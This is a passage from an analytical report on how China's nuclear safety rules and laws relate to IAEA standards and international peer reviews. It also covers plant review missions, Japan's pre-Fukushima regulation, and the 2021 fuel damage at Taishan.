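| HAF 103, draft (2021) | SSR-2/2 (2011, revised 2016) | 10, or 5 from the revision |

The editions of HAF 102 differ most in how they treat defence in depth, the principle that a plant needs several layers of protection so that if one fails, the next still holds. The 1991 edition had three levels: preventing departures from normal operation, detecting and correcting them, and controlling the accidents the plant was designed to withstand. The NNSA also mentioned emergency planning and special equipment for worse accidents, but gave them no level of their own.

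Its wording on severe accidents, in which the reactor core suffers serious damage, was correspondingly mild. It advised designers to take such accidents into account "within certain limits", and allowed them to use realistic calculations instead of the conservative ones required elsewhere. The rule didn't apply to natural or man-made events that would devastate the whole site and that nobody could guard against.

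By 2016, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA)'s *Safety regulation for design of nuclear power plant* set out five levels of defence in depth. The fourth deals with severe accidents and the fifth with emergency response, and the NNSA calls the independence of each level essential. The rule's list of exclusions no longer includes site-wide devastation.

The five levels predate the Fukushima accident. The IAEA included them in NS-R-1 in 2000, and the NNSA adopted them in 2004.

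### What happened to one requirement on the way

The IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, which replaced the 2012 edition in 2016, introduced a requirement that designers "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that could lead to high radiation doses or a large release of radioactive material. They must make the sequence physically impossible or show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

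Paragraph 2.3.4 of HAF 102 follows the IAEA's paragraph 2.11 idea by idea, in the same order. Designers must take practical measures to reduce the effects of accidents on people and the environment. They must practically eliminate the worst accident sequences and make sure that the more frequent ones have little or no radiological effect. The design should limit, or even remove "in technical terms", the need for protective action outside the plant. The IAEA adds that the authorities might still require such action, but the NNSA leaves this out.

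The omission makes the claim in the Chinese paragraph slightly stronger than the one in the IAEA original. A plant company could cite it to argue that people living near a new reactor don't need an evacuation plan, but the argument would be weak because the fifth level of defence in the same rule still requires emergency plans on and off the site.

The NNSA also changed a deadline. Under both texts, people who did not produce the design must verify it, but the IAEA wants them to finish before the plant starts operating, and the NNSA before the operator first loads fuel. The Chinese version is more precise, and probably more useful to an inspector who has to decide whether a company may go ahead. (Comparisons at this level of detail need some care with translations. The commercial English version of HAF 102 renders the same requirement as "eliminated practically" in one paragraph and "actually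 eliminated" in another.)

Practical elimination was already in the IAEA's 2012 edition, so it took over four years to reach the Chinese rule, HAF 102. But HAF 102's description of the fourth level of defence, with protective actions limited in area and time, follows the IAEA's 2016 revision almost sentence for sentence. The NNSA issued HAF 102 on 26 October 2016, so it probably worked from drafts of the revision, which the IAEA sends to member states for comment.

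### Ten years to revise the operating rule

The revision of HAF 103 was much slower. According to the National Nuclear Safety Administration's *《核动力厂调试和运行安全规定（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, a note explaining its draft of the new operating rule, the regulator had modelled the 2004 edition on the IAEA's NS-R-2. When the IAEA replaced that standard in 2011, the NNSA compared the new text with its own rule and decided not to begin a revision, because the new text didn't yet include the lessons of Fukushima.

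The IAEA published a version that included those lessons in 2016. The NNSA made another comparison in 2017, set up a working group in 2018 and commissioned ten special studies. It finished a first draft in 2019. In August 2020 it consulted 29 organisations, including government bodies, its own regional offices, research institutes and nuclear companies, and received 197 comments. A panel of its expert committee then proposed 75 detailed changes. The draft for comment was ready in November 2021.

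The regulator says it adopts those new IAEA requirements that suit China's national conditions. For instance, it adopted requirements on control rooms, water chemistry and configuration management (keeping a plant's equipment, documents and design consistent with one another as staff repair and modify the plant). It also took the section on ageing equipment from the IAEA, but rewrote parts of it to reflect Chinese experience.

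Some parts of the Chinese rules drew on sources other than the IAEA. The NNSA traces its rules on using accident probabilities in safety decisions to its own trials of the method and to a 1995 policy of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It defined the "safety basis", the commitments and analyses on which a licence rests, by combining an entry in the IAEA's glossary with a definition in US regulations. A requirement to find the root cause of serious reactor shutdowns came from a 1994 Chinese rule.

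The draft is more than a translation. It shows why a reader who finds a difference between a Chinese rule and an IAEA standard can't immediately tell whether the NNSA fell behind, deliberately adapted the IAEA's text, or preferred another source's text.

### The Nuclear Safety Law against what the reviewers wanted

In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to China* (2016), the reviewers asked for a law that guaranteed an independent regulator, transparency, and the operator's prime responsibility for safety. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's national legislature, adopted the Nuclear Safety Law, *中华人民共和国核安全法* (2017), on 1 September 2017, and it took effect on 1 January 2018.

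They got the last of these in full. Article 5 gives the operator "full responsibility" for nuclear safety and makes its suppliers responsible for their own part. The State Council's 1986 regulation and the 2003 law on radioactive pollution had already made operators responsible, and the 2010 team only wanted the new law to repeat the principle clearly. The National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA)'s draft operating rule, *核动力厂调试和运行安全规定（征求意见稿）* (2021), extends the operator's duty to managing the safety-related work of designers, manufacturers, builders and contractors. The NNSA also deleted a sentence from 2004 that had let the operating company delegate safe operation to the plant's managers.

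The law has a chapter on disclosure and public participation. Operators must publish information such as the safety status of their facilities, nearby radiation levels and an annual safety report, and they must consult the people affected by major safety questions. State and commercial secrets are exempt, and in the nuclear industry that exemption could cover a lot of information.

The law falls furthest short on independence, which the 2016 team wanted it to guarantee to the NNSA itself. Article 4 lists independent regulation among the principles of nuclear safety. The law also requires the regulator to assign technical reviews to organisations with no interest in the application, which addresses the conflict of interest over fuel facilities that the 2010 team had found. But it refers to the State Council's "nuclear safety regulator" without naming the NNSA, and leaves the regulator inside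 the environment ministry. The law satisfies the 2010 team better than the 2016 team, because the 2010 team had accepted that arrangement.

Some smaller changes also match remarks by the 2010 team. The reviewers noted that the 2003 law counted treatment and disposal sites for radioactive waste as nuclear installations but did not explicitly include storage sites. Article 2 of the new law includes them. The team had also remarked on the 2003 law's aim of promoting nuclear energy. Article 1 of the new law drops that aim and refers instead to sustainable economic development and the safe use of nuclear energy.

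The law does not settle the overlap in responsibilities between the NNSA and the health and workplace safety authorities, which the 2016 team also left unresolved. It covers nuclear facilities, nuclear materials and the waste from them, but many of the affected workers handle radioactive sources in hospitals and ordinary factories.

### The Atomic Energy Law

The 2016 reviewers also worried that the Atomic Energy Act, the law on promoting the industry, could restrict the NNSA's powers. They wanted the Act to leave nuclear safety entirely to the Nuclear Safety Law. The NNSA was discussing the drafts with the China Atomic Energy Authority to avoid contradictions.

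This concern was reasonable because the two laws have the same rank, and in Chinese law a later provision generally prevails over an earlier one. Careless wording in the new law could therefore narrow the regulator's powers without anyone amending the old one.

The draft passed its second reading in April 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA sent legal experts to China the following month at the Atomic Energy Authority's request. They held the IAEA's first national course on nuclear law in China, for more than 60 participants, with support from China National Nuclear Corporation. They also met the legislature's drafting officials and, separately, the NNSA. The Standing Committee adopted the law on 12 September 2025, effective 15 January 2026.

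Nothing in the IAEA's account suggests that the Atomic Energy Law takes powers away from the NNSA, but the account does not describe how the draft divided authority between the NNSA and the body that promotes nuclear energy. The order of the two laws at least helped the NNSA. The safety law had been in force for over seven years when the legislature gave the Atomic Energy Law its second reading, so the NNSA could defend powers it already had rather than fight to obtain them, as it would have had to if the Atomic Energy Law had come first.

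### Did the reviews bring this about?

The reviews can't explain why China began to copy IAEA standards, since the 1991 design rule predates the first mission by nine years. They don't explain the pace either. In 2016, the IAEA revised both its design and operating requirements, and China hosted a follow-up mission. The NNSA issued its new design rule within months, but took five years to produce even a draft of the operating rule.

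The Fukushima accident had more influence. In 2012 the NNSA issued technical requirements for improvements at existing plants, the government approved a long-term safety plan, and the legislature put the Nuclear Safety Law on its agenda. The 2016 reviewers examined and praised the safety plan. The accident also led the IAEA to revise the standards that China then followed. But it delayed China's operating rule by at least five years, because the NNSA wanted to wait for the international lessons before writing it. That delay would have mattered less in a country with fewer new reactors.

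Reactor exports may help explain why the design rule came first. A foreign regulator that uses IAEA standards can more easily assess a Chinese reactor if the NNSA has licensed it against nearly the same text. China's dealings with countries that import its technology were one of two policy issues at the 2016 mission, so the regulator was considering exports. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the NNSA doesn't give this reason in its note on the operating rule.

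China has also bought reactors from France, Russia and the United States, among others, and each design came with its home country's codes. The IAEA's requirements gave the NNSA a common standard for judging all of them. This fits the NNSA's early adoption of the IAEA standards and its later borrowing from US regulations, which it did without a review mission's recommendation.

The case that the rules came from domestic planning is strongest for the laws. A 2007 State Council plan had promised an Atomic Energy Act, and China was already working on the Nuclear Safety Law when the reviewers urged it to move faster. For lower-level rules, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) and its ministry, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, mostly cite experience at home. The ministry's *《核动力厂修改》（征求意见稿）编制说明* justifies a new guide on plant modifications on the grounds that a growing fleet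 had led to many more of them, while operators and regional inspectors lacked detailed criteria for telling important changes from ordinary ones. According to the NNSA's *《研究堆营运单位核安全报告规定（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, the regulator revised a 1995 rule on what research reactors must report because the Nuclear Safety Law required a reporting system and because both officials and operators had found some of the old criteria vague.

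The NNSA likewise explains the operating rule by citing the law, Fukushima, the IAEA's new standard and three decades of operating experience in China, but it does not mention the review missions. This is weak evidence against the missions' influence, because an official who has to persuade ministries and state companies may prefer to cite a law rather than foreign advice. But if the missions had been the main reason for the rule, the explanation would probably contain some trace of them.

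Licence extensions for old reactors show how hard it is to separate these causes. The 2016 team made a recommendation on them, and the draft operating rule of 2021 has a chapter on them. But the IAEA's 2016 standard covered them too, and the NNSA already had a trial policy and an expiring licence at Qinshan to deal with. China would almost certainly have written such a chapter anyway.

Advice also failed in one clear case. The NNSA decided to delay the operating rule only a year after the 2010 team had advised it against such delays.

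On this evidence, the reviews probably influenced some of the wording of China's rules and the order in which it filled its legal gaps, but they were not the reason it adopted IAEA standards. They may have mattered most for the Nuclear Safety Law, because the NNSA needed other parts of the government to agree and could cite an open recommendation from abroad.

### Keeping up, and living up to the text

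The 2025 mission returned to the problem of delay, asking for better processes to keep Chinese rules up to date. The IAEA doesn't name the outdated documents, but the history of the operating rule suggests that a better process would have to reduce the time spent waiting for revisions. Of the ten years between the IAEA's 2011 standard and the Chinese draft, the NNSA spent about six waiting for the revision and restarting its comparison, and about four on studies, drafting and consultation. It could have amended the 2004 rule in 2012 with whatever was already settled, and added the lessons of Fukushima later.

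While the old text remained in place, the NNSA issued trial policies on licence extension, maintenance and managing risk when equipment is out of service, and later worked them into the draft. Chinese practice was therefore probably ahead of the Chinese rule for some years. There is still good reason to update the rule, because a company might find a trial policy easier to dispute than a HAF rule.

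Practice can also lag behind the written rules. The 1991 design rule required designers to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Nineteen years later, the IAEA's reviewers found that no part of the regulatory system seemed to adequately cover how this principle was applied over the life of a nuclear facility.

The national radiation protection standard, GB 18871, had a different weakness. It was compulsory and based on the IAEA's basic safety standards, but the agency that issued it was responsible for product quality and quarantine, and left enforcement to others. The 2010 team warned that several authorities might each think they were in charge of a requirement, or that none of them might think so. The IAEA leaves each country to decide who enforces its standards, so a government can copy a standard without making that decision.

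Reviewers themselves sometimes have to rely on the text of laws and plans. To decide whether China had answered the 2010 recommendation for a single safety policy (R1), the 2016 team looked for each of the IAEA's ten fundamental safety principles in Chinese laws and plans. They found the operator's responsibility in the 1986 regulation and the draft safety law. They didn't find the protection of future generations stated anywhere, but judged that the legal framework as a whole implied it. They then closed the recommendation. This was a fair reading of Chinese law, but the team reached it without observing anyone apply the principles.

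Practical elimination would be even harder to check this way. The IAEA sets no numerical limit for "extremely unlikely", so two regulators could adopt the same wording and demand very different amounts of proof. To find out how much the NNSA demands, a reviewer would have to read an operator's safety analysis, the regulator's questions about it and the answers the regulator accepted. Reviewers on a two-week mission have time for very few of these.

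## Reviews of Chinese plants and nuclear security, and what was done about the findings

An OSART team examines a plant's operator, including its managers, control-room staff, maintenance crews and emergency planners. It does not examine the NNSA, so a favourable report on a Chinese plant is only weak evidence that the regulator is doing its job.

The NNSA is still involved. Under the procedure in the IAEA's 2022 brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*, the national regulator attends the opening meeting, comments on the draft report and receives the final one. The regulator, the plant or its parent company may pay for the review. The NNSA can also use the report to check whether the inspectors it stations at the plant had already reported any serious weakness that the foreign reviewers found in three weeks.

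### Three weeks at a plant

The IAEA created the service in 1982, three years after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*, most of the reviewers work at nuclear plants in other countries, and IAEA staff lead the teams. The teams usually spend more than half of the review in the field, watching people work.

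Each reviewer has a counterpart at the plant, often a senior official, who confirms that the reviewer has understood a translated document and that the work the reviewer saw was typical. This prevents misunderstandings, but it also lets the plant explain away awkward observations. The team then groups similar facts into an "issue", which becomes a recommendation or a suggestion.

A government requests an OSART mission for a specific plant 18 to 24 months ahead, so China chooses which plants the reviewers see, and those plants have plenty of time to prepare. A weakness found under these conditions is probably real and may well be worse elsewhere, but the reviewers' praise may not apply to the rest of the fleet.

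### Which Chinese plants have hosted a mission

The IAEA counts 13 missions and 10 follow-up visits to Chinese plants between 1989 and 2019. By May 2022, France had hosted 34 missions and the United States nine. France's fleet is about as large as China's but much older. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* and a few other records give dates for most of the Chinese missions.

| Date | Plant | Type | What the IAEA has made public |
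|---|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | Daya Bay | OSART | Findings scheduled for a seminar |
| October 1996 | Daya Bay | OSART | No report in the calendar |
| January 1997 | Qinshan | OSART | No report in the calendar |
| January 2004 | Tianwan | OSART | Report marked for download |
| March 2005 | Qinshan | OSART | No report in the calendar |
| August 2013 | Hongyanhe | Follow-up | No report in the calendar |
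| January 2017 | Taishan | Pre-OSART | Summary |
| January 2019 | Fangjiashan | OSART | Summary |
| June 2025 | San'ao | Pre-OSART | Press release; no report in the calendar by August 2025 |

The list is incomplete. The main mission to Hongyanhe must have taken place before the 2013 follow-up, and FactWire, a Hong Kong news agency, names Ling Ao as another plant that OSART teams had reviewed. The IAEA's totals also include a 1989 mission but don't name the plant. With these additions, the list covers ten of the thirteen missions. The 1992 mission to Daya Bay and the 2004 mission to Tianwan took place before the plants started operating, so they were presumably pre-OSARTs.

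In its calendar of reviews, the IAEA marks the 2004 Tianwan report for download but attaches nothing to the entries for Daya Bay in 1996, Qinshan in 1997 and 2005, or the Hongyanhe follow-up. An empty entry doesn't prove that a report is secret, since the Taishan entry is also empty and the IAEA has published a summary of that review elsewhere on its website.

The 1992 date comes from a file of Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO), *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Hong Kong* (1992). The file contains a draft programme for a seminar at which a speaker chosen by the IAEA would present the latest Daya Bay findings and take questions. The plant is close to Hong Kong, then a British territory, where many people had opposed it. If the talk took place as planned, it was an early attempt to use a peer review to reassure people across a border, and it was more open than a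 press release because the audience could ask questions.

### San'ao in 2025

San'ao is a new plant on China's east coast, about 90 km from Wenzhou. In mid-2025 its owner, China General Nuclear Power Group, employed about 1,000 people there and was building the first two of six planned reactors. The IAEA team arrived in June for a 17-day pre-OSART mission. Yury Martynenko, an IAEA safety officer, led the 15-member team, which included three IAEA staff and experts from nine countries.

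A pre-OSART ideally takes place three to six months before the operator first loads fuel. By then the operator has hired and trained staff, written procedures and started running some of the systems, but the reactor is not yet radioactive, so problems are relatively cheap to fix. At San'ao the reviewers covered eleven areas: leadership and management, training, operations, maintenance, technical support, learning from operating experience, radiation protection, chemistry, emergency preparedness, accident management, and commissioning (the testing of finished systems before the plant enters service).

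The reviewers identified three "good performances" to share with other plants. San'ao had digitised its quality control, used an AI system with the radiographic films that reveal hidden flaws in welds and other metal parts, and used another AI-supported system to start up equipment during commissioning. The IAEA's announcement doesn't include error rates for either AI system, which another plant would want to know before copying the idea. The IAEA reserves the term "good practice" for what is "outstanding and proven", so the reviewers may have found these systems promising rather than proven.

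The team recommended that the plant's leaders train staff to make better use of error-prevention tools. These are simple habits, such as repeating an instruction back to the person who gave it or pausing to check a label before operating a switch. They matter most during commissioning, when people are operating unfamiliar equipment.

The recommendation on severe accidents concerned what staff would do once the reactor core was damaged. The reviewers wanted San'ao to finish formalising its guidelines for this situation, its procedures for mobile equipment, the training of the people involved and the running of the facilities they would use. Mobile equipment usually means pumps and generators that crews can bring in when the installed ones fail, as they did at Fukushima. China's design rule had required protection against severe accidents for two decades, as the fourth level of defence in depth.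 San'ao was due to enter commercial operation the following year, and the operator's part of that protection was still incomplete. This isn't alarming in itself, because a plant under construction always has unfinished paperwork. It matters more whether the operator completed the work before it loaded fuel, and only a follow-up or the NNSA's own inspection could establish that.

The last published recommendation was about work on or near energised equipment, where people can be electrocuted. The team told San'ao to comply consistently with its own standards and documented requirements. In other words, the plant had the right rules but some of its workers did not always follow them, which reviewers would have missed if they had only read the rules.

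The IAEA gave these three recommendations as examples and did not say how many it made in total. It planned to send the final report to the Chinese government within three months, by late September 2025. A follow-up normally takes place within two years of the mission, so this one would be due by mid-2027.

### Taishan and Fangjiashan

The closest comparison is with Taishan, in southern China, which another pre-OSART team visited from 9 to 26 January 2017. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (Pre-OSART) Mission to Taishan* (2017) lists 13 recommendations, 10 suggestions and 9 good practices.

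Several of the main findings concerned the difficulty of finishing a plant while starting to run it. Construction, commissioning and operations groups each brought their own fire hazards to the site, and the reviewers wanted the plant to assess and control the combined risk. They also wanted better precautions against foreign material, such as loose tools or metal shavings, which can get into a pipe and damage equipment further along. They found that the plant needed a stricter process for approving chemicals, so that none would harm safety equipment.

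Taishan also had to finish its arrangements for nuclear emergencies on the site, approve them and test them in drills before it loaded the first fuel. The San'ao team made a similar point about severe accidents eight years later. Both reviews suggest that new Chinese plants complete their preparations for accidents late, though two plants are too few to establish a pattern, and the same may be true of new plants everywhere. It would be useful to know whether anyone at San'ao had read the Taishan report, since the IAEA publishes findings so that plants can learn from one another.

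Taishan's good practices included a way for emergency workers to get news of their families quickly, so that they could concentrate on the emergency. Almost any plant could adopt this inexpensive idea, which shows why the IAEA collects good practices as well as faults.

The two reactors at Fangjiashan, part of the Qinshan complex in Zhejiang province, were already running when the reviewers came in January 2019. The team had experts from twelve countries, including the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. In the IAEA's *OSART Mission to Fangjiashan NPP* (2019), they made 11 recommendations and 11 suggestions, and recorded four good practices. One was a recorded voice message to stop people from entering the wrong building, and another was a computer system that helps staff assess a severe accident and forecast its course.

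The main findings at Fangjiashan are more worrying than those at either new plant. The reviewers concluded that the operator did not always set its safety expectations high enough or communicate them clearly, and that it "does not always create an environment that ensures the reporting of deficiencies". If people at a plant don't report small faults, its managers can't correct them, and everyone who relies on the plant's records, including the NNSA, gets too favourable a picture. The NNSA's oversight of safety culture, which was still incomplete in 2025, should catch this kind of problem.

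The third main finding was that some of the plant's working practices did not fully control contamination or keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. This again matches a weakness the 2010 team found in the regulatory system. Neither match proves that weak supervision caused the plant's problems, since plants in countries with experienced regulators receive similar findings. But reading the two kinds of report together can teach someone more about Chinese regulation than reading either alone.

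The IAEA's reviewers praised management's commitment at Taishan, Fangjiashan and San'ao. In the Fangjiashan summary, they also criticised the operator for low expectations. Such praise is probably a courtesy, and the findings are probably more informative.

### Four years of reviews at Qinshan 1

Taishan and Fangjiashan invited the reviewers back after about eighteen months. But the best public example of a Chinese follow-up comes from a related service, Safety Aspects of Long Term Operation (SALTO), in which IAEA teams review how an operator prepares to run a reactor beyond its original lifetime.

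The licence for Qinshan 1, China's oldest power reactor, was due to expire in 2021. World Nuclear News' *Long-term operation of China's oldest reactor assessed* lists a preliminary mission in October 2015, the full review in June 2017 and a follow-up in May 2019. Meanwhile, the operator applied to the NNSA for a 20-year licence extension.

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA assesses long term operation of China's Qinshan 1*, the five experts who returned in 2019 found that the plant had coordinated its ordinary programmes better with its work on ageing. They also found that it had put ageing programmes into practice for electrical and control equipment, and that its staff had become more competent. Some issues remained, and the IAEA reported that the managers were determined to deal with them. The IAEA marks the follow-up report for download, so outsiders can check the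 details.

The IAEA gave the draft report to the NNSA as well as to the plant, which was useful then because the NNSA had to decide on the licence extension. An operator can take its time over a recommendation, but a regulator with the same report can make the remaining work a condition of the new licence, which the IAEA cannot do. The procedure gave the NNSA this option, whether or not the NNSA used it.

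### What the 95% figure measures

The IAEA judges OSART's success partly by what operators have done by the time a team returns. In an analysis of 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018, it found that operators had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95% of the findings. The 2022 brochure gives a newer figure of over 97%, based on 93 follow-ups between 2001 and 2018. The increase does not show that operators improved, because the newer sample added earlier years but no later ones.

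Both figures cover plants worldwide, and the IAEA gives no separate rate for China with either. The samples presumably include at least one Chinese plant, because the 2013 Hongyanhe follow-up falls within both periods.

At a follow-up, two IAEA staff members and two or three outside experts spend about a week at the plant. They interview staff, read documents, inspect the work and decide the status of each finding. The IAEA organises the original review, leads the team that judges the response, and calculates the success rate. That rate can still be accurate, because experts from other plants take part and can see whether a procedure exists and whether people use it. But "satisfactory progress", the category for unfinished items, is a matter of judgement, and reviewers who depend on invitations have some reason to be generous. Counting these items can also raise the rate substantially. In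 the 2016 review of the NNSA, it raised the closure rate from 78% to 90%.

The sample also leaves out plants that never invited a team back. By May 2022 the IAEA had conducted 213 missions but only 156 follow-ups, so at least 57 missions had none. Some of these were too recent for a follow-up, and others took place before follow-ups became standard in 1989. Even so, an operator that ignored its recommendations has little reason to request a follow-up, so the true rate across all missions is probably lower than 95%. China's record of ten follow-ups to thirteen missions is close to the worldwide ratio.

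Even a perfect rate would not show how many accidents the reviews prevented. The reviewers don't try to judge a plant's overall safety or review its design, so an operator could carry out every recommendation and still have an accident from a cause the team hadn't examined. A finding about a sign on a door also counts as much toward the percentage as one about an emergency plan. And some operators would have fixed the problems without foreign advice, particularly the ones they had identified while preparing for the mission.

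Plant managers who have hosted reviews credit them with some of their plants' improvements. Randy Lockwood of Ontario Power Generation, whose Pickering plant in Canada hosted an OSART in 2016 and a follow-up in 2018, attributed its progress "in part" to the recommendations. Dan Bigu of the Cernavoda plant in Romania said his staff had sometimes gone further than the reviewers asked. The IAEA chose these managers for its own article, so they are hardly representative, but it is believable that a review contributes to part of a plant's progress.

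A better test of whether reviews improve safety would track unplanned shutdowns, workers' radiation doses and equipment failures for several years before and after a review, and compare them with the record of similar plants that were not reviewed. Severe accidents are too rare to use as a measure. The comparison would be difficult because governments choose which plants to put forward and may choose the best-run ones. The 95% figure is good evidence that operators who invite a team back have usually taken some action on its advice. That is an important condition for the reviews to improve safety, but only one of several.

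### Opening nuclear security to foreigners

Security is harder to open to foreign reviewers than safety, because a thief or saboteur could use a list of weaknesses in a plant's fences, alarms or guard rotas. China nevertheless invited an IPPAS mission in 2017, the first in the country according to China Daily's *UN nuclear watchdog conducts first security advisory mission in China*.

Joseph Sandoval of Sandia National Laboratories, which develops components for US nuclear weapons, led the eight-member team. According to the IAEA's announcement, the team spent two weeks reviewing the laws, the regulatory framework and the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities. The reviewers met the China Atomic Energy Authority, the Ministry of Public Security, the customs administration and the NNSA, among others. They also examined how China was carrying out the 2005 amendment to the international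 convention on physical protection, which it had ratified in 2009. To see the practical side, they visited Fangjiashan, which hosted its OSART sixteen months later.

The IAEA said that China maintained "strong and sustainable nuclear security activities" and that the team had made recommendations, but did not list them. The IAEA's 2019 calendar likewise lists IPPAS missions to Belgium, Lebanon and Uruguay without reports, while its SALTO entries have reports that anyone can download. Confidentiality probably made the visit possible, since few governments would let an employee of a foreign weapons laboratory study their guards if the results would be published. But it also means that outsiders have to rely on the host's account of what the reviewers found and what the host did about it.

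An outline of the advice emerged nine years later, when Li Ziping, a director-general at the China Atomic Energy Authority, said the 2017 team had recommended faster legislation on nuclear security, a better regulatory framework and more investment in security staff. Li was speaking about the follow-up mission, which ran from 29 June to 10 July 2026. The reviewers unanimously found "comprehensive and systematic improvements", according to a release from the authority reported by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Li cited regular security exercises, modern protection at newly built reactors and a new system of supervision at the national, industry and company levels.

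None of this is a list of closed and open findings like the one the IAEA's reviewers drew up for the NNSA in 2016. The authority hosted the review and was describing its own work. The team's unanimous conclusion still has some value because China could not have written it alone, but it doesn't show whether the laws are complete or whether the plants now have enough trained guards.

The follow-up also included a small modular reactor, a much smaller type of power reactor that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. Karine Herviou, the IAEA's deputy director general for safety and security, said that no IPPAS team had reviewed the protection of such a reactor before. By then the programme had carried out more than 100 reviews in over 60 countries, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. Herviou called the review a milestone and said that other countries could copy the good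 practices the team had found. Because the report is confidential, they can do so only if China shares the details. China may be more likely to share them through its nuclear security training, which by Li's count has included nearly 4,000 foreign specialists from 72 countries.

China may not have opened its most secret sites. The only facility the IAEA named in 2017 was a commercial power plant that already received foreign visitors. The two missions show that a government can let foreign experts, including one from a rival's weapons laboratory, examine how it guards a reactor, provided it chooses the site and the findings stay confidential.

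## What accidents, disputes and other countries' reviews show about the method

A follow-up mission can establish whether a host country acted on the advice it received, but not whether the first team examined the right things. It also gives a neighbouring country that distrusts the host little reason to believe the result. Accidents, disputes and reviews of countries other than China provide some evidence on both problems.

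### Japan, four years before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had hosted an IRRS mission in June 2007.

According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), ten senior regulators from nine countries spent only six days on the mission. They reviewed the regulation of power plants but not radiation protection, which Japan had left out of its request. André-Claude Lacoste of France led the team, which included Liu Hua, who later headed China's NNSA.

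The reviewers found a comprehensive legal framework and praised NISA's staff for their openness. The good practices they identified included NISA's programme for managing its relationships, which they called "well-structured and comprehensive". They also thought NISA had thoroughly investigated major events at plants and made the operators respond.

NISA was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The reviewers nevertheless considered it effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, and only suggested that the law could make this clearer. Their high-priority advice was that Japan should clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that also wrote safety guides, and that NISA should plan its staffing, develop its management system and pay more attention to human error. They also told NISA to keep its relations with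 industry "frank and open yet formal".

After the accident, a commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, reached a very different view of the same agency. In the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". He wrote that Japan had left regulation to the bureaucracy responsible for promoting nuclear power, and that the industry had come to accept resisting regulators and covering up small accidents. In a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and on the way Japan had organised regulation, rather than on incompetent individuals. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*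 (2012) quotes the commission's finding that the regulators and TEPCO had "deliberately postponed decisions".

The commission also described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. The commission was much better placed to discover this than the IAEA team. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission's ten members held 900 hours of hearings and made nine trips to nuclear plants. They also knew an accident had happened, which makes it much easier to see which postponed decisions mattered.

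Hindsight explains only part of the difference. NISA's organisation chart showed in 2007 that it was part of the ministry, and the reviewers knew this. They seem to have accepted that officials could regulate nuclear power independently of colleagues who promoted it under the same minister. The NNSA, by contrast, is in a ministry that does not promote nuclear power. But the experienced regulators who reviewed NISA took its independence largely on trust, and a later team could do the same with the NNSA's.

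Japan did little with the advice it got. NISA stayed in the economy ministry, and the government had not hosted a follow-up mission by the time of the accident. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, later said the 2007 mission had raised a problem with the country's inspection system but Japan never acted, according to Claims Journal (2016).

The accident would probably have happened even if Japan had followed all the advice, since none of the reviewers' priorities concerned tsunamis or backup power. An IRRS team does not review the design of a plant. The 2007 team visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, and sixteen days after the mission ended, an earthquake shook it harder than its designers had allowed for. It would be unfair to blame the reviewers for failing to predict this, but a government that cited their report as proof that its reactors were safe would have been badly mistaken.

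Japan's experience after the accident supports the case for peer review, because the country returned to it and benefited more than before. In September 2012 the government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which was outside the economy ministry (World Nuclear News, *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator*). The new regulator hosted a full mission in January 2016. Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who led it, called the inspection system "very complex and very rigid" and said that inspectors should be free to go where they wanted at any time. The authority's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted the criticism.

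This time Japan changed its inspection system. The regulator reviewed the system and revised its rules, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body. It then invited a follow-up mission in January 2020 on the 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions from 2016. The new system came into force that April, nearly thirteen years after the first mission. Reviewers had given similar advice to two Japanese regulators, but only the second, which had recently replaced its discredited predecessor, followed it.

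### Damaged fuel at Taishan

China has had no accident comparable to Fukushima. The best-known test of its openness came in 2021 at Taishan, a plant in southern China that had hosted a pre-OSART mission four years earlier. Taishan's first reactor was the first EPR, a French design, to start commercial operation. The French utility EDF owns 30% of the plant, and its subsidiary Framatome designed the reactor and helps support it.

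On 14 June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome had written to the US Department of Energy about an "imminent radiological threat". According to CNN, the company also alleged that the Chinese safety authority was raising the acceptable limits for radiation outside the plant so that the operator would not have to shut it down. EDF confirmed that radioactive noble gases had built up in the reactor's cooling water. These gases, such as xenon and krypton, escape from nuclear fuel when the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, leaks.

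Framatome had a reason to use strong words. In 2019 the United States restricted exports of nuclear technology to China General Nuclear Power Group, the plant's majority owner, so Framatome needed American permission to use its US experts on the problem. An urgent safety risk was a ground for granting that permission quickly. The warning may still have been accurate, but Framatome's letter was a request for a waiver and shouldn't be read as a neutral assessment.

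The NNSA and its ministry responded two days after the CNN report. They estimated that about five of the more than 60,000 fuel rods in the core, or less than 0.01%, had damaged cladding. The plant's design allowed for 0.25%, or some 150 rods. They said that no radioactivity had leaked into the environment, and denied having approved higher limits for radiation outside the plant. They said they had instead reviewed a limit on noble gases in the cooling water inside the reactor.

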